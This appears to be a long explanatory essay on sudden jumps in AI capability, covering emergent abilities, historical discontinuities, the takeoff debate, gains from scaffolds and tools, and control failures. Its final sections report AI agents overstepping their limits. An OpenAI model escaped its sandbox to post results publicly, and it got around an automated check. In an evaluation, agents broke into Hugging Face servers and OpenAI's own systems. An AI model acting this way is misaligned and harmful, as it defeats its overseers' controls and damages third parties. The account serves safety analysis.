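Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models saved at many stages of training on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, and C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the Brier score, and the probability the model gave to the correct option. All three began to improve only after the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and until then the Brier score was no better than random guessing. A continuous metric smooths out a jump only if the probability of the right answer was already rising before it, and in these tests that probability was not rising.

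This result fits the loss thresholds that Pachocki described for OpenAI's models better than it fits Schaeffer and colleagues' account. It does not contradict their findings on LaMDA, since the tasks were different and they never claimed to explain every case, but it rules out the stronger claim that a better metric will always show signs of an ability before it appears.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of small models, including word length, vocabulary and how far the distribution of the model's words differs from a reference. None of these measures has a pass mark, so a scoring threshold is unlikely to explain the breaks, but results from small models may not hold for large ones. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains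 some reported jumps and leaves others unexplained. Researchers have seen sharp transitions within a single training run, both in the loss on individual examples and inside the network. They do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends four checks for anyone who claims to have found a real jump: changing the metric, scoring easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompt, and looking for a mechanism inside the network. Separate scoring helps because an average over easy and hard questions can show a threshold that neither group shows alone. Varying the prompt helps because a larger model may simply be better at working out the task from a few examples.

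### Jumps in the history of technology

If progress in most technologies is smooth, a claim that AI will jump needs more support. AI Impacts looked for past jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it substantially updated in 2020. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

discontinuity = (new value − previous value) / earlier yearly progress − years elapsed

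In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new invention has now raised it to 800 units. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, explosives, ships, book production and chess programs. They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a hundred. Many of these occurred in sparse or noisy data, where a large departure from the trend means little, so the researchers also judged by eye whether each one was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events caused a clear jump of at least a hundred years in some measure, including the first pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. Such jumps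 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

That percentage is weak evidence about technology in general, because the researchers chose cases that looked like jumps. They found these cases through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. AI Impacts therefore treats the frequencies as something like an upper bound for similar technologies.

The choice of measure matters here as much as it does for language models. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but it is unclear whether they made explosions any cheaper. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accounts for this. Grace (2020) also reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that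 jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as size, than in measures closer to its overall purpose.

Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a real jump. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther after 1903, but their speed had no effect on the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole way. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they beat the record, held by a liner, by a factor of about four. Intercontinental missiles later broke the record in a similar way. Grace thinks someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump, because a rocket has to reach a very high speed to cross an ocean at all. That forecast was possible because physics fixed the speed required, but nobody has a comparable formula for the loss at which a model will be able to find serious flaws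 in software.

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the two AI trends it examined. The best chess program's rating rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, except for a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin, was only a few years ahead of earlier results, though those covered only two years. Two trends are a small sample, and ten years is a coarse threshold. A company that reviews its safeguards once a year could be unprepared for a one-year jump, which the study would not have counted.

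Grace also observed that fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend, which may matter more for AI than how often jumps occur.

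### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

The same disagreement is part of the long debate about "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, has been the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a sudden one. They debated the question at length in 2021, using GPT-3 as their main example.

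In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some period of four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of 19% a year over those four years. His main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. Companies will therefore invest heavily at every stage and leave few large, easy improvements for a latecomer to find.

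Yudkowsky compares AI progress to human evolution. Human brains are larger than chimpanzees' but built on much the same plan, yet only humans have been to the Moon. In his view, AI may spend years at a level with little economic value, like a chimpanzee's, and then cross a threshold after which its abilities compound quickly. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so nothing pushed chimpanzees to make the most of what they had. He argues that AI companies do select for useful abilities and would exploit a weaker version of such an ability straight away.

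By one estimate made during the debate, GPT-3 was a year or two ahead of the earlier trend in predicting text. Gradualists saw this as a modest step that an observer could have foreseen by extending the trend. Yudkowsky thought it was more important to know when models would write working programs or break into computers, which nobody could predict from a graph of perplexity. Similarly, he wrote, a smooth trend in brain size would not help people predict when humans would land on the Moon. He suspected that somebody could find smooth trends in hindsight behind even the end of the world.

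Christiano answered that he would happily use trends to forecast benchmark scores, the jobs AI does and what people pay for it. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if those were the wrong ones, and he was sceptical of a view that came without any. Yudkowsky replied that the important events are milestones that people find hard to define even afterwards, which makes them nearly impossible to bet on.

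Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which to state probabilities: whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, because he gave the outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did, but both thought it unlikely. On the other hand, Yudkowsky had said he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4 followed benchmark trends but seemed hardly smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Most people who used GPT-4 found it much smarter.

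Much of the disagreement is about which quantity has to be smooth. Christiano can be right that revenue and benchmark averages grow smoothly while Yudkowsky is right that particular dangerous abilities jump. Averages are of little help to a developer choosing safeguards for one model, who needs to know about those particular abilities.

### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Speaking for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he had joined in September, he said that AI abilities would probably grow much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. In a podcast interview a week later, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year. On the same podcast in 2023, Christiano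 had given very powerful AI a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. His expectations have clearly changed a lot, though the figures are only loosely comparable because they may describe different events.

The mechanism he has in mind is a feedback loop, in which each model speeds up the research that leads to the next, rather than Yudkowsky's hidden threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains that better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better models. The loop has to be strong enough to keep accelerating when the supply of computing power stays fixed. If good ideas become harder to find faster than the models improve, each round takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades.

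As part of his evidence, Christiano said that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Like Pachocki, he thinks machine learning could advance similarly, and he notes that it attracts far more investment. By AI Impacts' measure, a decade of progress in a month is a discontinuity of about ten years, which just meets the study's threshold. But mathematical progress has no agreed unit, so this estimate is a judgement.

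He also cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark made up of freelance jobs of about ten hours each. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said AI systems did under 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and do about 40% now. Under the pⁿ formula, if a job fails whenever one step fails, going from 2% to 40% takes a little more than a fourfold reduction in errors per step, whatever the number of steps. That is fast for one year, but far less startling than a twentyfold rise in completed jobs. Two scores are not enough to tell whether errors were already falling at that rate.

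The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

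Infobae reports that Christiano raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data in which he has low confidence. Mowshowitz, who also takes the risk seriously, is more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below half, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome. He points out that with exponential growth, small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different dates.

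### Why smooth progress can still be too fast for controls

A developer needs time to find out what a new model can do and to put safeguards in place. Suppose that each generation of models improves on the last by the same amount but takes 30% less time to develop, so that the intervals between generations are 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 months. Suppose also that testing takes three months and building safeguards takes another three. The developer has time to spare in the first two intervals. In the third, the next model arrives just before the safeguards for the current one are ready, and after that the developer falls further behind with every release. This happens even though ability plotted against model generation is a straight line.

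Companies can try to deal with this by deciding in advance what they will do when progress reaches a certain speed. Anthropic has set its threshold at two years of progress in one year, if AI is the plausible cause. Rodriguez reports that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 it did not believe it had reached the threshold. In early November it told investors that it might do so imminently, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it already had. The plausible range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, so the data cannot show whether the company has passed a threshold of 2. A sudden jump would have been obvious, but when acceleration is gradual, a company can pass its own threshold some months before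 anyone agrees that it has. If it waits for that agreement before putting safeguards in place, it will spend those months without them.

Checking models also gets harder as they improve. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely difficult for people to follow, so that companies will have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems. Holding a system back until safeguards catch up also requires preparation. In the interview, quoted at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano says that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that somebody would steal the system or the methods behind it. He would therefore have companies pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect both.

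## The view that the abilities are already there and a change of setup releases them

A model's weights determine how it continues a text, but its setup determines how many tries it gets, what it can look up, and whether it can run a program it has written and read the error message. People who attribute sudden gains to the setup think a trained model can often already do every part of a job. In their view, the jump comes when somebody supplies what the model lacked to do the whole job, which may be a year after training ended.

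### What each change adds

A tool takes over a task that the model does badly. A language model may get a long multiplication wrong, but it doesn't need to multiply well if it can tell that a question calls for multiplication and type the numbers into a calculator. Similarly, a search engine supplies facts that were missing from the training text.

A scaffold joins many short pieces of work into a long one. Each time a program calls a model, the model has only the text in that call, so it can build on earlier work only if something has kept a record. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that record-keeping can add a great deal even to a model that does something trivial. For example, a model might be able to answer only whether a one-way street leads directly from one place on a map to another. To find out whether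 there is a route from the railway station to the harbour, the scaffold keeps a list of reachable places, starting with the station. It uses the model to check for streets leading out of each place on the list, adds any new places, and stops when it reaches the harbour or has no places left to check. On a map of 100 places, this takes at most 9,900 questions. The scaffold and model together can determine whether a route exists between any two places, although the model checks only one street at a time.

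A model with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size could not find a route on every map if it had to answer the whole question at once. The proof assumes that some problems in the class NL, which includes this one, lie outside TC⁰, the class of problems such a network can solve. This is a conjecture, but most complexity theorists believe it. Letting the model write a very short chain of reasoning does not remove the limit. So "already there" is only partly right, because the single steps were in the weights but the ability to find a route came from the model and scaffold together.

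A larger token budget lets a model write down intermediate results and read them back, though *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the benefit varies sharply between benchmarks. A longer running time helps because programs take time to compile and experiments take time to finish, and an agent that must stop after ten minutes never sees the results of anything that takes longer. More time does not guarantee success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of software repair, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one, because agents that were making no progress kept going. Agents that tested their work after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success.

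Several agents can explore different approaches at once and correct each other's mistakes, but they have to compress what they know into messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls this a coordination tax. According to *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance typically rises and then falls as people add agents, and in logical reasoning it can fall from the start. Performance also depends heavily on how the agents share their work. In *WybeCoder* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote programs by dividing the work into smaller goals. Up to a budget of about 1,200 calls, giving one team more computation helped more than running a second, independent copy of the team.

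Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a few thousand examples cannot teach it much chemistry. People often describe light fine-tuning as releasing an ability because it can teach the model to answer questions using chemistry it learned in pretraining.

Safeguards can make a model look less able than it is. A model that declines every request to attack a computer network scores zero on a test of such attacks, whether or not it could carry one out. Testers therefore switch off refusals and classifiers for some evaluations. The increase in the score shows how much ability the safeguards were hiding, which would become available if somebody later removed them.

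### Why one addition can open a whole class of tasks

Suppose repairing a program takes five steps: finding the right file, understanding the fault, writing a change, running the tests and interpreting the results. A model does four of these correctly 95% of the time each but cannot run the tests. If the repair fails whenever any step fails, the success rate is zero. If the model gets a terminal that it uses correctly 95% of the time, the rate rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%, even though the model is no better at the other four steps. Its success rate also jumps on every other task for which only the terminal was missing.

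When an ability depends on two missing components, adding either one alone achieves nothing. A developer who tests additions one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but a customer who happens to add both would see the ability jump. Ten optional additions can be combined in 1,024 ways, including 45 pairs, so nobody tests them all.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from chemistry. GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of chemistry, but in a chat window it could only write about it. Boiko and colleagues connected several copies of the model to web search, laboratory equipment manuals, a way to run code, and a liquid-handling robot. Given a single instruction, the agent could look up a procedure, write the code for the robot and synthesise the substance. Other results from the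 same year show that a scaffold cannot always supply what is missing. Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents could generally do the easiest, such as finding a password among a computer's files, but none managed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

That component may be skill in the model itself. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of one tool-using model struggled to learn to use its tools, and that step-by-step reasoning helped larger models more. A tool that is nearly useless to one generation of models can therefore let the next generation do a new class of tasks. Someone who looked only at the tool, or only at the model's loss, would not have predicted the jump.

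### A hundred attempts at a task with a 2% chance

Repetition is the simplest change of setup. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing some task. A tester who tries it five times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. But the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Thirty-five attempts are enough for an even chance. The model is the same in the fifth attempt and the hundredth.

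The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but one model's attempts at a task often fail for the same reason. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction. If the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts is ρ, then k attempts are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred attempts are equivalent to about nine, and the chance of success drops from 87% to 17%.

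A model that completes 2% of the tasks in a benchmark might have a 2% chance on each, or it might always complete one task in fifty and never the others. With a hundred attempts at each task, the share solved at least once would rise to 87% in the first case and stay at 2% in the second. Real results fall between these extremes. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of about 3,000 tasks in scientific software on one attempt and 27.9% within three. If each attempt at every task had had an independent 22.8% chance of success, the model would have solved 54% within three. In 20 of the 46 families of software, it solved no tasks within three attempts.

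The other assumption is that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose a checking program accepts 90% of correct answers but also 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts at our 2% task, 20 are correct and the checker accepts 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 wrong answers. An accepted answer is therefore right 27% of the time, and making more attempts doesn't change that. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives this kind of limit for imperfect checkers in general. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same difficulty in practice. With enough samples, a model produced at least one correct answer to over 95% of a set of mathematics problems, but voting and automatic scoring often failed to pick it out. Repetition therefore helps most where a correct result is easy to check, as with a program that has a thorough set of tests or an attempt to log in to a computer.

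Repetition helps some models much more than others. *CausalDS* (2026) gave three models ten attempts at each of a small set of data-analysis problems. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same however many attempts it had. On yes-or-no tasks, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B came close to Astra's score if one success in five attempts was enough, but did much worse if all five had to succeed. Someone who needs only one success can therefore use a weaker model, perhaps one with fewer safeguards.

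### Measuring a change of setup in training computation

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score with the enhancement. Then estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it. The gain is

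CEG = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved performance on that test as much as five times the training computation would have. The later study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies the same idea to improvements in training.

Meta's researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model of about 6 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools. GPT-3's training had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20 times Toolformer's 1.5 × 10²². Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, one estimate treats the gain as equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 0.1% of the original training. On translation, Toolformer gained almost nothing, even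 with the translator.

The review sorts enhancements into five types. Costs are multiples or fractions of those of the unenhanced model.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Cost of each answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
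| Scaffolding | An agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Better fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, a gain of 5 equals one year of growth and a gain of 20 equals about 1.9 years (ln 20 / ln 5). These figures count only growth in computation, and training methods also improve, so the same amount of overall progress would take less time.

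### How far to trust the figures

For their review, Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments but used results that other researchers had published for models such as GPT-3, PaLM and early versions of GPT-4. They say they have little confidence in any single figure. Researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their method look good. A weak baseline also inflated the figure for step-by-step reasoning, because Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models that were probably better trained, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The eighth gave no meaningful figure because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one.

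Compute-equivalent gain is unreliable when extra training hardly raises the score, because C′ then becomes enormous even for a small improvement. The reviewers fitted a curve to the results for cleaned data combined with voting and got a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark, which they consider implausible. The most dramatic changes of setup have no compute-equivalent gain, because they produce agents that do what no model can do alone. GPT-4, for example, could not have moved a liquid without the robot, however much it was trained. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that the gain from a training method can depend on the amount of computation at which it is measured, so a figure from a small model may not hold for a large one.

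The gains also can't be multiplied together. A calculator and a program that checks answers may each give a gain of 20 on arithmetic, but both work largely by catching the same mistakes, so together they may give little more than 20, and one shouldn't expect 400. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns of this kind but had too little data to measure them.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

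The step to reasoning models is the largest recent change for which an estimate exists. In August 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that this step had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, within a range of 1 to 100. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have done with about nine times the training computation. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement. Epoch AI attributed roughly half the gain to the additional training and half to longer reasoning during use.

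Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the improvement came from longer reasoning. Even with its extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI had counted the benefit of this as an effect of training. Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the length of its answers and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line. On a mathematics benchmark, training raised the score by 6 percentage points at equal length, and up to 30 times as much reasoning raised it by another 28. Longer reasoning thus accounted for 82% of the gain, and for 63% and 92% on two other tests. Both analyses assume that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

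The 28-point gain required both the training and the larger budget, because the training taught the model how to use long chains of reasoning. Without that training, the old model might have gained very little from 30 times the budget, so Ord's result does not mean that a larger budget alone would have produced most of the gain.

Researchers also disagree about how much such gains cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more tokens simply because people give it longer jobs, and proposes comparing its cost with the cost of a human doing the same work. A falling price is less reassuring for safety because it lets customers afford more setups.

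Two attempts to quantify these gains are much rougher. Another of Ord's papers, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests treating each tenfold increase in computation at the time of use as about a fivefold increase in pretraining (0.7 orders of magnitude), so a hundredfold increase would equal about 25 times the pretraining. The paper warns against relying on such formulas, because the benefit depends on the task. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites threefold annual growth in effective training computation from all post-training enhancements, but calls the figure "purported" and leaves it out of its main estimate.

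*TasteVal* (2026) found a much smaller effect from a single scaffold. It tested how efficiently Claude Opus 5.0 used computation when planning AI experiments. A scaffold that made the model think harder improved efficiency by a factor of 1.38, equivalent to 1.4 months of progress, but cost 53% more. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may have had no effect. This factor measures research efficiency rather than compute-equivalent gain, but the result suggests that adding another layer of scaffolding to an already strong agent may add little.

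### Whether later models absorb the gains

Developers often build a successful enhancement into their next model. Users once had to ask for step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning models now do it by default. If this always happened, each enhancement would help only temporarily. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software repair. OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, outscored a minimal one by 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the choice among three scaffolds explained 0.3% of the variation in which tasks the models solved. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one.

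Every scaffold in these comparisons let the model edit files and run commands, so none lacked a component that the task required. The results show that a developer who has tested a strong model with one good coding agent will probably not learn much from testing it with a second. The comparisons did not test how the model would have done in a chat window, and a poorly suited scaffold can still make a large difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on repair tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another.

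Some gains from scaffolding are also hard to train into a model. Gai and colleagues trained student models to imitate the complete record of a scaffolded model's work. On bracket-matching problems and a small puzzle game, a student of the same size never matched the scaffolded model, whatever data it was trained on, but larger students did. On competition mathematics, a scaffold that called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times reached 43.6%, while a student of that size levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap. Developers can therefore train a model to do what a scaffold does, but they may need a larger model or longer written reasoning. They can then put the larger model in a scaffold too.

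Absorption does not change models that people already have. Someone who downloaded a model's weights two years ago can run that model with this year's tools, a combination its developer will not have tested.

### Who can make the change, and who would know

The developer changes the setup whenever it adds a tool to a product or raises the default token budget, and its customers can change it too. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. By April, the most popular new project on GitHub, a site for sharing software, was AutoGPT, a program built outside OpenAI. It had the model divide a goal into smaller tasks, store them in memory and carry them out with access to the internet.

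People who hold a model's weights can do all this and also retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and they don't need a laboratory. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. They found that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% of the original training, which would be under $5,000 for a model of that size. *Mingbird* (2026) is a scaffold for small open models that run on an ordinary Windows computer. Some of the work no longer needs a person either. For example, in *Self-Harness* (2026), a model with fixed weights reviews its own failures and proposes changes to its scaffold, and a program keeps the changes that pass its tests.

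Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other means. Such developers can increase a model's dangerous abilities without intending to. For instance, a pharmaceutical firm might teach an agent to plan syntheses for medicines, but much of the same skill applies to making poisons.

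The original developer may know nothing about this. When customers reach a model over the internet, the scaffold usually runs on their own computers. The developer receives a series of requests, each of which may look like an ordinary question about code, and would have to connect them to see that they form one long task. It cannot see what the customer does with the answers, or which other companies' models are working on the same job. If the weights are public, it receives nothing. Williams and colleagues add that the people who modify a model often don't know enough about the underlying model to judge the risk themselves. Estimating the gap would require both the customer's knowledge of the setup and the developer's test results.

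## The view that the controls were at fault

A company can inspect the setups in which it runs its own models, though it cannot see every setup its customers use. In the worst AI incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or using their own models, mostly with safeguards they had deliberately switched off. According to AI as Normal Technology, computer security professionals largely blame the companies for failing to take basic precautions, and do not think AI reached a new milestone. The publication shares its name with an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and reject treating it as a separate species, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025).

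AI as Normal Technology's analysis of the incidents separates alignment (training a model to avoid harmful actions) from control (limiting from outside what it can do). It argues that AI companies have put most of their attention and money into alignment. OpenAI could have prevented its worst incident by using known control techniques or by following existing norms for how organisations manage risk. So the remedy is partly organisational. Companies need people whose job is control, and standards that require them to use the tools they have.

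The analysis disagrees with the security practitioners on one point, their view that companies can control AI agents just by applying thirty-year-old security methods. It predicts that today's techniques will fall behind unless companies invest in better ones. It also concedes that the original essay overestimated how likely companies were to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

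The clearest example of neglect is Anthropic's delay in applying its bioweapon classifiers to contractors' chats. The classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed them in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. There was no break-in, and Anthropic knew about the danger and had already built the safeguard, so an unexpected jump in the model's ability does not explain the delay. The three best-known incidents are harder to judge.

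### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Before letting staff use the model, OpenAI evaluated it with tests intended for models that do shorter jobs. Staff then gave it work that could last hours, days or weeks. It ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what a model can reach.

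In one task, the model improved a method for training small language models as part of a public contest. Its instructions were to post the results only to the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's rules were to post them publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other participants had already copied the idea, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the contest. In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When an automated check stopped it, it found a way to continue that the check did not recognise, and told the user what it was doing.

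OpenAI discovered these failures because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. It paused access, added safeguards and later restored access for some staff. Transformer calculates in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* that the company did not disclose the GitHub incident until at least ten weeks after it happened, and notes that the announcement of the mathematical result had not mentioned any misbehaviour.

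### Checks on single actions

Many safeguards on AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. This works poorly when the harm comes from the order or combination of actions. For example, an office may allow an employee to open the customer database, save a spreadsheet and send an email, but together these routine actions can leak the whole customer list. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess what a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from another set of incidents it reported in October, according to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026). Those incidents had limited effects and did not involve customer data.

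Long runs cause two other problems. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so a model that respects a restriction in a ten-minute test may break it after ten hours. A long run also gives the model more chances to find a weakness in its sandbox, just as repeated attempts help it complete a task it usually fails.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small number of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these same failures and the model did not always attempt the same thing in a replay.

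### The Hugging Face incident

The second case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran *ExploitGym*, a test of hacking ability, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of comparable scale. In the test, a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and intended the agents to work offline, most of them separately.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the classifiers, system instructions and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. It gave some agents far larger token budgets than customers get. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one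 another came from this group.

Agents found ways to communicate across separate runs and to reach the internet, and began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The break-in gained the agents no points, and most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring program would require more.

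OpenAI's staff had several warnings, which appear in the company's two accounts:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages and going online without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the security response |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which they traced to *ExploitGym* | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
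| 4–5 July | An outage, then signs that agents had taken over an internal service | The security team repaired the service; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
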